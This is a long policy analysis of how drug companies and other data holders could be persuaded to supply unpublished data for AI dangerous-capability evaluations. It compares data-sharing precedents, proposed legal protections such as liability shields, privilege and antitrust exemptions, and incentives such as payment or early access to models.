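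The ten companies' joint training ended with the MELLODDY project in 2022. The partners had planned to offer the platform as a paid service, and CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY* says they expected follow-up activities to start in 2023. The project's clearest legacy is the federated learning program from Owkin, the AI company that ran the central server. pharmaphorum's *Owkin taps Linux Foundation to open-source its AI learning software* reports that Owkin released the program for anyone to use. Later projects have also learned from MELLODDY.

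Federated learning is the wrong tool for much of what an AI evaluator wants to do. It protects a company's trade secrets, but it produces a model that is better at predicting which molecules are toxic. If the companies' data is hazardous, the trained model may be too. However, MELLODDY's platform also tested models on data that each company had held back from training, and shared only anonymised scores. Evaluators could copy this testing method without training anything.

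### Clinical-trial data

Trial results are less likely than toxicity records to help someone make a weapon, but they contain information about patients. Several organisations now hold trial data for drug companies and handle researchers' requests. They differ in how much control the company keeps.

| Platform | What it offers | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| YODA, at Yale University | Mainly trials by Johnson & Johnson | Yale's team, after reviewing each proposal |
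| Vivli, a non-profit | Trials from many companies and universities | The contributor or an independent panel |
| Project Data Sphere, a non-profit | Cancer trials, mainly the patients who received the comparison treatment | The platform approves users, who can then download most of the data without a separate proposal |

*Perspective on Data‐Sharing Requirements for the Necessary Evolution of Drug Development* describes YODA as an honest broker and says that Duke University's clinical research institute has done similar work for Bristol Myers Squibb. The company usually pays the broker a fee to handle requests in place of its own staff. A company that lets outsiders decide which requests to approve also avoids the suspicion that it approves only friendly researchers.

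Companies joined partly because of outside pressure. In the early 2010s, campaigners accused them of hiding unfavourable trials, and the European Medicines Agency prepared to publish the clinical reports that companies submit with applications for new drugs. In 2013 the European and American industry associations promised to share trial data with qualified researchers. Since 2018, leading medical journals have required authors to state whether they will share data from their trials.

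Drug companies have faced no comparable pressure to contribute to AI evaluations. Patients who volunteer for a trial can reasonably expect the results to benefit science, but few people outside AI safety know that a toxicity archive could help to test a chatbot.

Researchers used the platforms less than supporters had hoped. By the end of 2015, they had requested only about one in six of the more than 3,000 trials available through three early platforms. Preparing a trial's data costs money even if nobody requests it, because someone has to remove or disguise details that could identify patients. An AI evaluator can avoid most of this waste by deciding what its test needs before asking a company for data.

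According to the same article on drug development, the companies also limited what they shared to low-risk data from drugs that regulators had already approved. By then, a company has its patents and has shown the regulator its results. Its willingness to share such data is weak evidence that it would share results from drugs still in development.

### Prediction contests with secret answers

Some drug companies have given unpublished results to contests that test prediction software. These contests are the closest precedent for data holders contributing to AI evaluations, because the organisers used the data to measure how well the software performed.

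CASP, the oldest, has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. The organisers publish each protein's amino acid sequence, teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the real ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so well in 2020 that many biologists considered the basic problem largely solved. They could trust the result because the teams could not have seen the real structures beforehand.

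Most of CASP's proteins have come from academic laboratories. Drug companies were more important in the Grand Challenges run by the Drug Design Data Resource (D3R), a US government-funded project at the University of California San Diego. AbbVie and Genentech gave data for the first challenge in 2015, Roche for the second, and Janssen and Novartis for later ones.

Roche's contribution concerned a protein called FXR, which helps to control bile acids. It consisted of 102 measurements of how strongly different molecules acted on the protein, and 36 detailed structures showing how molecules attach to it. The contest, which ran from September 2016 to February 2017, had two stages:

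1. The organisers gave the teams the molecules but not the results. The teams predicted how the molecules would attach to the protein and ranked them by strength.
2. The organisers released the 36 structures but kept the measurements secret. The teams ranked the molecules again, so the organisers could see whether knowing the structures helped.

Afterwards the organisers released the measurements too. Forty-nine participants had submitted 262 sets of predictions, so a single contribution tested many methods at once.

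The companies stood to benefit from the answer because they use this kind of software to choose which molecules to make, and a fair test shows which programs are worth using. They could also contribute results from projects that no longer needed to be secret.

| | D3R contest | Test of a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the data holder gives | Selected unpublished results | Selected unpublished results |
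| Who sees the questions | Every team | As few people as possible |
| What happens to the answers afterwards | The organisers publish them | The evaluator may have to keep them secret |
| How often the test can run | Once | Many times, if the answers stay secret |
| What a high score means | Good news for the data holder | A warning |

Publishing the answers let outsiders check the organisers' work and gave scientists new data to improve their software. An evaluator could also publish harmless results once it had tested all the AI models it wanted to compare. OpenAI's Bio-Probe already used academics' unpublished results in a similar way. But publishing measurements of very poisonous molecules would create the hazard the evaluator was trying to study.

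Publishing results also makes them unusable in later contests, so each contest needs new ones. CASP can get enough new results because laboratories solve new structures all the time and it runs only every two years. AI companies release important models every few months, so an evaluator would need either a steady supply of new results or a way to keep the old ones secret, such as a secure enclave.

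D3R's Grand Challenges stopped after the fourth, which began in 2018, while CASP is still running. D3R depended on a government grant and occasional gifts from companies. CASP also relies on grants, but many laboratories supply its proteins, and it became famous enough for scientists to want their work included.

### Data in exchange for a better model

Newer projects offer companies something they can use almost immediately. In 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which lets other companies use some of its prediction models. In return, those companies let Lilly use their data to improve the models through federated learning. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies applied and that Lilly accepted only about 50 by April 2026. Lilly interviews applicants and assesses the quality of their science, partly to avoid the uneven contributions that were a problem in MELLODDY.

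That response suggests that companies will consider sharing data when they need what they get in return. It doesn't show how much data they have contributed, and many of the 600 may have been more interested in using Lilly's models than in contributing. A small company with few results also has much more to gain than a large one with many.

Larger companies have joined the AI Structural Biology Network, which uses technology from the software company Apheris. Without revealing their data to each other, they are training OpenFold3, a public model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. The improved model is meant to be available to everyone, so companies outside the network would benefit too. Members may still think it worthwhile to contribute because their own data makes the model better at the kinds of molecules they study. Five drug companies are also testing federated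 learning on antibodies and similar medicines in a project called FAITE.

Some scientists now think generating new data might be easier than sharing what companies already have. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that companies might do better to generate data together and publish it than to try more complex federated learning. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, in which Pfizer and others are measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. OpenBind, a British-led project, plans to publish large numbers of structures. Archives mostly cover molecules related to known diseases, whereas a new project can choose the experiments most useful to a model.

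AI evaluators that commissioned harmless experiments of their own would have to keep the results out of public databases until they had finished testing.

### Why the comparison goes only so far

| Project | What companies got | Who held the data | Who paid | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTOX | A searchable collection of toxicity studies | Lhasa, with private data kept by its owners | The EU and the companies | Software firms sold the system, and eTRANSAFE took over much of the data |
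| eTRANSAFE | More toxicity studies, linked to clinical data | Lhasa held the animal data | The EU and the companies | Its sharing guidelines are available to other projects |
| MELLODDY | Slightly better prediction models | Each company | The companies, public grants and Nvidia | Joint training ended, but the software is public |
| YODA | Credibility and less administrative work | A university broker | Companies usually pay such brokers | It became a long-term service |
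| D3R | A fair test of software they use | The organisers, until publication | The US government | The contests stopped |
| TuneLab | Access to Lilly's models | Each company | Lilly runs the platform | It is still new |

Companies needed a reason to join in every case, usually better drug research. A typical eTOX member contributed about 150 compounds and could search data on nearly 2,000. A company that contributes to a dangerous capability evaluation might receive a score for someone else's AI model, which won't help its drug research. An honest broker can make contributing safer but can't give the company a comparable benefit.

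A data consortium can keep running without public money if its members value it enough. TransCelerate, a non-profit that drug companies set up and fund, has its own shared toxicology database. TransCelerate's *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb Leverage Data Sharing* describes how researchers at Shionogi, while investigating damage to the adrenal glands, searched the database for studies of drugs with a particular target. Members have a reason to keep paying for a database that helps their own research. They would have no such reason to pay for an AI evaluator, so it would probably need long-term funding from a government or from AI companies.

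An evaluator could still reuse eTOX's sensitivity levels and Lhasa's experience as a broker, but would need to base the levels on possible harm as well as commercial value. About 320 results would be enough for a reasonably precise test, and if 13 companies split them evenly, each would have to contribute only about 25 compounds. They could start with compounds already in the eTOX collection, leaving out the nearly 20% that are approved drugs, since a model's training data may include information about them. The companies would have to agree to this new use and check each compound for hazards, but the results are already extracted and in a standard form.

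## Would legal protection bring data holders in?

In the drug company example, removing all legal risk was enough to make contributing worthwhile. Several groups have proposed laws or official guidance that would reduce such risks. A proposal would help a data holder only if it protected the data holder as well as the AI company, and removed a risk the data holder actually faces. Legal protection could also do harm if companies used it to hide wrongdoing or to collude.

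### Permission to work with foreign experts

Under US export rules, a company may need a licence before it shows controlled biological information to a foreign member of an evaluation team. Bloomfield and colleagues want the two agencies that run these rules, BIS and DDTC, to start by publishing guidance. The guidance would explain which licences suit AI safety tests, guarantee a decision on each application within a set time, and confirm that Americans who run genuine tests aren't breaking the ban on helping to develop biological weapons.

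Guidance would be quick to write, but many contributors would still have to apply for a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore also propose a licence exception under the Commerce Department's rules and a matching exemption under the State Department's. Approved organisations could then test models with foreign specialists without applying each time. The authors suggest these conditions:

- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
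- The organisation follows biosecurity rules and screens its staff.
- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to review.
- It undergoes periodic audits.

A company might abuse the exception by describing an ordinary commercial transfer as a safety test. For example, it could send a production method to a foreign subsidiary and call the recipients evaluators. Records and audits would make this risky for the company, but they would do less about a genuine evaluator who later takes a job abroad and remembers what they read.

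Bloomfield and colleagues write mainly about AI companies and outside evaluators, but a data holder can also be an exporter, as when a biotechnology company emails a confidential answer to a Canadian evaluator. If the exception covered only the evaluator's own transfers, it could leave that company unprotected. The agencies could avoid this by also covering anyone who sends material to an approved evaluator. A contributor would then only have to check that the evaluator was on the approved list, not the nationality of everyone on its team.

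Bloomfield and colleagues also want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. But an export exception would not let a government laboratory share classified information, because separate secrecy laws apply. Neither agency appears to have adopted the proposals.

### Most liability shields are for AI companies

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes a safe harbor, a legal rule that would protect developers from specified liability if they submit their models for independent biological testing and address the risks that testers find. This could persuade more developers to accept testing, since they might otherwise face lawsuits if their models helped someone cause harm.

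A drug company that supplied the test would get no protection from SecureBio's safe harbor. It might be slightly worse off, because a victim who couldn't sue the developer would have more reason to look for another defendant, such as a company that had written a faulty test.

Other proposals also protect AI companies. Hopkins and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to set biosecurity standards and NIST to accredit outside evaluators, who would certify companies that meet the standards. A certificate would be strong evidence in court that a developer had taken reasonable care. Hopkins and colleagues criticise a California bill, SB 813, that would make courts presume a certified developer had been careful unless the claimant proved otherwise. They fear developers would look for the least demanding certifier.

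*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through audits, disclose them promptly and fix them. Lehane, writing for OpenAI, asks Congress to override state laws on AI safety for companies that work with CAISI.

One U.S. Senate bill appears to cover suppliers of test data, but it would protect them only from antitrust claims. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July, would cover organisations outside the federal government that share information or assistance to test for serious AI risks, and it defines assistance to include data and staff.

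| Proposal | Who would get protection | Would a supplier of test data be covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Developers that submit models and address the risks found | No |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Certified developers and deployers | No |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Audited AI companies that disclose and correct problems | No |
| Lehane | AI companies that work with CAISI | No |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Organisations approved to run tests with foreign experts | Depends on the wording |
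| Schiff and Banks | Organisations outside the federal government | Yes, but only against antitrust claims |

Congress could protect companies that share test data in good faith from liability if a thief misuses the data or a developer relies on a faulty test. A small change to the scheme that Hopkins and colleagues propose could also help these companies. If NIST checked how securely evaluators store data, a company that shared only with accredited evaluators would have good evidence that it had been careful.

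How much a shield would achieve depends on how likely a successful claim is. The worked example assumed a 1% chance of losing $100 million, but nobody is known to have brought such a claim. If the true chance were 0.1%, the company's total expected loss would fall from $1.8 million to $0.9 million, which is less than the $1 million it expects to gain. It should then contribute even without a shield, and a shield would mainly reassure nervous lawyers. Victims would lose little from the shield, because they would rarely have won without it. If 1% is right, the shield would persuade more companies, but victims would also lose more.

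### Would immunity make contributors careless?

The main objection to a liability shield is that companies take precautions partly because they fear lawsuits. Suppose a company plans to send hazardous records to an evaluator. It could spend $0.2 million to check the evaluator's security and remove the most dangerous details, which would cut the chance of a $100 million disaster from 1% to 0.2%.

| Legal rule | Company's expected cost with precautions | Without precautions | Cheaper choice | Expected harm to others |
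|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for any harm | $0.4 million | $1.0 million | Take precautions | $0.2 million |
| Complete immunity | $0.2 million | $0 | Skip them | $1.0 million |
| Immunity only with precautions | $0.2 million | $1.0 million | Take precautions | $0.2 million |

Complete immunity saves the company $0.4 million and increases the expected harm by $0.8 million. Immunity that depends on meeting a security standard avoids this problem, but victims still bear the remaining harm unless they can sue the evaluator. Allowing them to sue would be reasonable in many cases, because the evaluator controls the data after receiving it.

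Somebody would have to write the standard. The biosecurity data levels could be a starting point for data about viruses, but toxicity records would need a separate standard. Companies may do only what the standard requires, so the government would have to keep it up to date.

Congress could also exclude gross negligence from the shield, meaning extreme carelessness such as posting hazardous results on an open website. People could then still sue over the worst conduct, but the shield would be less reassuring, because a claimant could allege gross negligence and force the company to hand over documents before a judge decided whether the allegation was true.

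An expiry date would make Congress check whether the shield had increased sharing or caused harm. But the lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity law show that short renewals can leave newcomers unsure whether to start sharing. Toxicity data can stay dangerous for decades, so the shield would have to keep covering contributions made before it expired. Lehane recommends expiry dates for federal AI regulation in general, but the bill by Schiff and Banks doesn't include one.

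### Keeping reports out of court

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives US hospitals a privilege over reports about medical mistakes, meaning a right to keep them out of legal proceedings. Before the Act, a nurse's frank report of a drug mix-up might have become the best evidence in a patient's lawsuit. Now the hospital can send such a report to an officially listed patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals and advises them. Courts generally can't order anyone to produce a report sent this way.

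In 2019, the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals considered the work valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped prevent further incidents. Many hospitals that did not take part thought the scheme duplicated their other safety work.

The privilege is not the only reason for these figures. Since 2017, larger hospitals have also had to join a patient safety organisation, or run an accepted alternative, to be included in certain health insurers' networks. Progress was also slow. The national database meant to combine the reports published its first results only in 2019.

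Congress could create a similar privilege for AI test data. In the earlier rat study example, the privilege would stop patients' lawyers from demanding the evaluator's copy of the result and the drug company's frank note about it. None of the proposals in the table above would do this. The Schiff and Banks bill exempts from public-records requests only the notices that companies send the Justice Department before they agree to delay a model.

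Companies could abuse legal protection to hide evidence. One that feared a lawsuit over a drug could send the damaging studies to an evaluator and then claim that they were privileged. The patient safety law prevents this kind of abuse by leaving original medical records open to the courts. Courts have still had to argue about which documents the privilege covers. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida both limited it for reports that state law already required hospitals to make.

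If a privilege for test data had the same limit, it would protect less than a company might expect. A toxicity contribution consists mostly of original results, which patients' lawyers could still get from the company. The privilege would be more useful for new material, such as a scientist's explanation of a failed experiment or the graders' comments on a model's answers.

### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

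In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost made the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to the public database. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has since received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years.

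A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it some other way. The protection is limited in several ways:

- The violation must have been unintentional.
- It must not involve a crime or an accident.
- The pilot must not have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The FAA can still record that the violation happened.

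These limits address much of the worry about carelessness. A pilot who breaks a rule on purpose can't avoid the penalty by reporting it, and a second violation soon after the first could bring the full penalty.

NASA's role would transfer well to AI evaluations. A company might tell a neutral body things that it wouldn't tell its regulator, and the body could remove the company's name before passing the material on. The immunity would transfer much less well. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude already risks a penalty and can reduce that risk by reporting. A drug company that has done nothing wrong has no penalty to escape. Immunity would only remove the legal risks of contributing, which the company can already avoid by keeping its data to itself.

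Hospitals are closer to the drug company's position, because the patient safety law removes a risk that comes from writing the report. But both schemes collect accounts of mishaps, which have little commercial value. A pilot loses nothing if another airline reads about the wrong altitude, and wants other pilots to know, whereas a drug company has good reason to keep a toxicity result from its competitors.

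### Antitrust

Antitrust protection matters mainly to competitors that pool their data or agree on common terms for contributing.

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on possibly replacing the guidelines they withdrew in 2024, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes. CEI, a free-market research group, replied that the agencies should write guidance specifically on AI safety and security. By August they had issued no such guidance.

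An honest broker may reassure data holders less than it used to. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Justice Department argues that intermediaries can help competitors collude and that modern AI can extract sensitive information from old or combined data. These concerns mainly apply to prices and business plans, but a group of drug companies would still want to know how the department would treat toxicity results.

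The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reported that most of a group of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption for AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate releases for safety, though they thought guidance would be useful. One expert said that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another pointed out that regulators can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law.

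Those experts were answering a question about delaying products, which can directly harm customers. Sharing old toxicity results is much less likely to harm them. So the experts' opposition is weak evidence against a narrow exemption for test data, though their point about the flexibility of guidance still applies.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that guidance wouldn't be enough because it wouldn't stop private claims or claims under state law. For cybersecurity, regulators issued guidance in April 2014, but companies were still uncertain, so Congress passed a law 20 months later. The article's authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which supports the Schiff and Banks bill and advised its sponsors.

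*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill as help for AI labs and security researchers, but the bill's wording would also cover a drug company. To use the exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed AI risk. The listed risks include models that could substantially help someone develop chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. Price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of cost information would remain illegal.

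Data holders could have trouble meeting the exclusive-purpose condition, because the bill allows other purposes only if they make up an "insubstantial part" of the action. A security vendor that contributed partly for publicity, or for an early look at a new model, might fail this test. The more an evaluator offered contributors in return, the harder it could be for them to show that safety was their only real purpose.

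Data holders might also welcome the bill's requirement that anyone who receives the data use it only to deal with AI security risks and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. An AI company that used a toxicity test to improve its own drug-design model could lose its exemption. The drug company would still need a good contract, because the bill wouldn't give it a new right to compensation.

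An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, might suit a pharmaceutical consortium better. It covers joint research, including testing and the exchange of research information (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Courts have to weigh a qualifying project's benefits against its harms, and a successful claimant can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. According to Just Security, the Act is too formal for AI researchers who need to compare notes quickly. That is a smaller problem for drug companies, which took years to set up their earlier data consortia. But members have to notify the government, which publishes their names, so the Act wouldn't suit companies that want to contribute anonymously.

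Regulators can also review a specific plan in advance and state whether they would challenge it. This often takes months, which is tolerable for a consortium but too slow for an evaluator that has only days to test a new model.

The Schiff and Banks bill faces political resistance because it also covers agreements to delay AI models. Representative Bob Latta had proposed a similar exemption in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*), and senators had tried to put one in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", an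 attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

These critics object to a coordinated slowdown. The bill covers delays and information sharing in separate clauses, so Congress could pass the sharing clause alone, giving data holders the part they need without deciding whether AI companies may agree to slow down.

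### Which barriers the law can lower

Export guidance should come first because the export rules clearly apply to some contributions, the agencies can clarify them without Congress, and clearer rules would help companies that lend experts as well as those that share data. A liability shield tied to security standards could come next, mainly to help with hazardous data. A legal privilege would encourage franker explanations, and antitrust guidance would help groups of competitors.

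Some legal barriers would be harder to remove. Congress could let a security vendor ignore its promises to customers, but customers might then stop trusting the vendor with their records. Congress also can't change European privacy law, which would still apply to patient data held by many drug companies.

The company would also still have to prepare the data and risk helping its competitors. In the worked example, these costs come to $0.8 million even with no legal risk, and the company would do even better if a competitor contributed first. Hospitals get useful advice from their reports, and pilots who report can escape a penalty. A law that only made it safe to contribute to an AI evaluation would give data holders no comparable incentive.

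## Would payment, privileged access or an obligation bring data holders in?

In the worked example, the drug company expected contributing to bring in $1.0 million and cost $1.8 million. Somebody could close that $0.8 million gap by paying the company, by offering it something it can't easily buy, or by penalising it for refusing.

### What the money has bought so far

Governments already spend millions on dangerous capability evaluations, and the UK publishes its larger contracts on the website Find a Tender. Notices there titled *AI Safety Institute* (2024) and *AISI ChemBio* (2025) record two awards to the consultancy Deloitte. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a larger award, which the non-profit Rethink Priorities UK won against 17 other bidders. Another notice covers recruiting volunteers for uplift studies, with about 200 per study.

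The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, split its tender into six lots (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). A group led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (FAR.AI, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026), and SecureBio will supply ready-made and custom biology tests over three years (SecureBio, 2026). In the United States, CAISI's chosen suppliers include the consultancy Signature Science (Signature Science, 2025). The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists finance, picked 11 projects from more than 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

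| Payer | Sum | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £400,000, then £950,000 | Chemistry and biology benchmarks, marking schemes, human baselines and expert grading |
| AISI | £5 million | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy |
| AISI | £5 million | Volunteers and a platform for about 20 uplift studies and 20–40 other studies |
| European AI Office | €9.08 million for all six lots | Risk models, tests and related technical help |
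| CAISI | Orders of up to $3 million | Chemistry and biology benchmarks |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million | Eleven projects, including a benchmark and uplift study on industrial control systems |

Nearly all this money pays for labour. The suppliers named here are consultancies, non-profits and universities, and none of the awards is described as buying a company's existing records. Both Deloitte notices list price as the only award criterion. Choosing on price works when several bidders could do the same job, but a company with a unique archive has no competitors to keep its price down.

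The AI Security Institute (AISI) also offered prizes in late 2024, when it invited anyone to propose a test of whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. Applicants whose designs passed a first review got £2,000 for computing. AISI would usually pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a finished test that met its criteria, based on £100–200 per hour of work. Around the same time, it hired a small firm to administer a fund for buying outside tests, under a £2.3 million contract (Contracts Finder, 2025).

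Paying people before they build anything expensive makes competing for a prize less risky, and £15,000 is a decent sum for a programmer with a few free weeks. But a drug company could spend all of it on legal fees. The hourly rate also ignores the work of obtaining data. A toxicity result that took a year to obtain might take two hours to turn into a question, and would earn £400 at most.

### Setting a price

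The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. Judging the worth of a test question is even harder for an evaluator, because it depends on how future models answer the question.

The simplest solution is to pay the company what the contribution costs it. Suppose the drug company in the worked example supplies 320 results, enough for a reasonably precise test. Closing its $0.8 million gap would take $2,500 per result. If the government also halved the legal risk, about $940 per result would be enough. The example's figures are invented, but even the higher total is less than AISI's second contract with Deloitte, so money on this scale is available.

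A flat price would attract the least revealing results. Suppose the evaluator offers $2,500 per result, and releasing a dull result costs the company $500 while releasing a revealing one costs it $10,000. The company will sell only dull ones. The evaluator could protect itself by buying 20 results first, testing a few open-weight models on them, and paying for the other 300 only if the models' scores differ from their scores on public tests.

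It could also pay a bonus for questions that separate strong models from weak ones. But models do badly on any question whose answer key is wrong, so paying for difficulty alone would reward mistakes. If the answers came from unpublished measurements, somebody would have to check the original laboratory records to catch those mistakes.

Under US pesticide law, a company that wants to sell a pesticide similar to a competitor's can rely on safety studies the competitor has already submitted, as long as it offers to pay. If the two can't agree on a sum, an arbitrator decides, often starting from what the studies cost to produce. An evaluator and a drug company could agree to the same arrangement, which would let the drug company send its data before the price was settled.

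### Who should pay

AI companies profit most from advanced models, which is a good reason to charge them. But *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) warns that an outside evaluator that needs repeat business from the companies it assesses has a reason to go easy on them. A large drug company would feel this pressure less than a small evaluator, because losing the fee would hardly affect it.

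A pooled fund weakens the link between the payer and the test. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors supported the AI Safety Fund, and the Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that the Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, then took over and now manages the money. Nobody has shown that this affected any grant, but a contributor who wanted visible independence would have preferred the original arrangement. The fund also paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, but the most useful tests take place before release.

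Congress could charge AI companies a compulsory fee and let a public evaluator spend the money on data. The companies would then pay for the tests without choosing who supplied them. American drug companies pay a similar fee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications, and they owe it whether or not the agency approves the drug.

### Access to stronger models

AI companies can also offer early or less restricted use of their models. The largest example began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promises up to $100 million in free use. That would average about $2 million per organisation, more than twice the drug company's $0.8 million gap. Access could therefore be worth enough to change a company's decision,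 and providing it costs the AI company less than the list price.

Anthropic asked for little in return. Partners agreed to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the permanent scheme that has since replaced this arrangement. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the company's terms for biologists.

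| Scheme | Who can apply | What applicants have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of their security work, and basic security controls |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Also stricter controls and evidence of their work |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that attack-test critical systems, such as power grids | Also proof that they may test such systems, and a list of tasks the tier below doesn't allow |
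| OpenAI: biology | Vetted organisations | Proof of identity, a legitimate research purpose and security commitments |

Neither company's published requirements include test data. An in-house team that applies for Red Team Access can submit a redacted report of one of its own tests, but only as evidence that it does this work. Users do give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These logs show what users ask but lack the checked answers that an evaluator needs.

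The closest thing to a trade involves two American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. AI CERTs reports that they get early access to Anthropic's new models in return for supplying real biological problems that test Claude's reasoning. This is weak evidence, because AI CERTs is a training company with no part in the deal. The problems also seem intended to make Claude more useful to scientists, although a model that solves them might have some dangerous skills too.

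An AI company would have trouble trading model access for test data, because access has become easier to get with each new announcement. In June 2026 Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations into Glasswing, and since October individual researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in two days. A security vendor that can already get the model has no reason to hand over records of break-ins in exchange for it.

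If Anthropic required test data in exchange for access, it would shut out hospitals and small software projects that need protection but have nothing to contribute. It would be fairer to give everyone the same basic access and offer contributors something extra, such as free use or a few weeks' head start. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that provides free use to open-source developers who fix flaws. A similar fund could just as easily reward people for building tests.

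Access is also an unreliable reward. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 because of export controls, and restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. A contributor that had accepted access instead of money might have received nothing during the weeks of the suspension.

### When a contributor depends on the model it helps to judge

SecurityWeek reports that security companies such as Dragos, Tenable and TrendAI have joined Glasswing. Suppose a company like these builds a product on an AI model and also supplies questions for testing it. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer might delay the next version or tighten its safeguards, and the company's product would suffer. To avoid this, the company might hold back its hardest material.

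A security vendor like Booz Allen could also be biased the other way, since it could profit from an alarming result. An evaluator can't assume that the two motives cancel out.

The AI company's power to withdraw access makes the problem worse. Anthropic can narrow or end a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms are broader and let it suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary to protect its services "or its business". There is no sign that either company has used these powers against a critic, but a contributor's managers could still worry about it.

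A few precautions would help. The AI company could grant access before the test begins and for a fixed period, so that the result can't affect it. An independent evaluator could choose which of the contributor's questions to use, and a different organisation could grade the answers. The evaluator should also publish the contributor's financial links to the developer. Even so, access is a better reward for advice on realistic threats, which others can check, than for a secret answer key that nobody else will see.

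### Results for contributors only

A body could share AI evaluation results only with organisations that had contributed data. This would discourage free riding, as a similar rule does in the Cyber Threat Alliance.

The obvious objection is that safety findings should reach everyone who might be harmed, and Glasswing shows how quickly it can prevail. Partners originally signed confidentiality agreements, which an Anthropic spokesperson said they had wanted themselves. US Representative Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to reconsider the agreements, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic began letting partners share their findings with other companies, regulators and the public, as Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* reports.

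Quartz (2026) reports that partners must still give software makers time to fix a flaw and leave out details that could help an attacker. Large banks have passed findings on to smaller ones outside the programme. A member bank has good reason to do this, since an attack on a small bank can spread to the banks it deals with.

An evaluator could avoid most of the objection by withholding only information that nobody needs for protection. It would tell the public whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. If a threat were urgent, it would warn everyone at risk at the same time. Contributors would get a private report on how each model did on their own questions. A drug company could use this report to choose a model to buy, much as the companies that gave data to D3R learned which prediction software worked.

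Giving contributors a report of how models perform on their data costs the evaluator almost nothing, and competitors can't get the report without contributing. But the reward is small, because a company can already test commercial models on its own data. The evaluator would mainly save it some effort and perhaps offer results on models that are not yet on sale. The report would also need protection, because a list of the hazardous questions a model answers well would be useful to an attacker.

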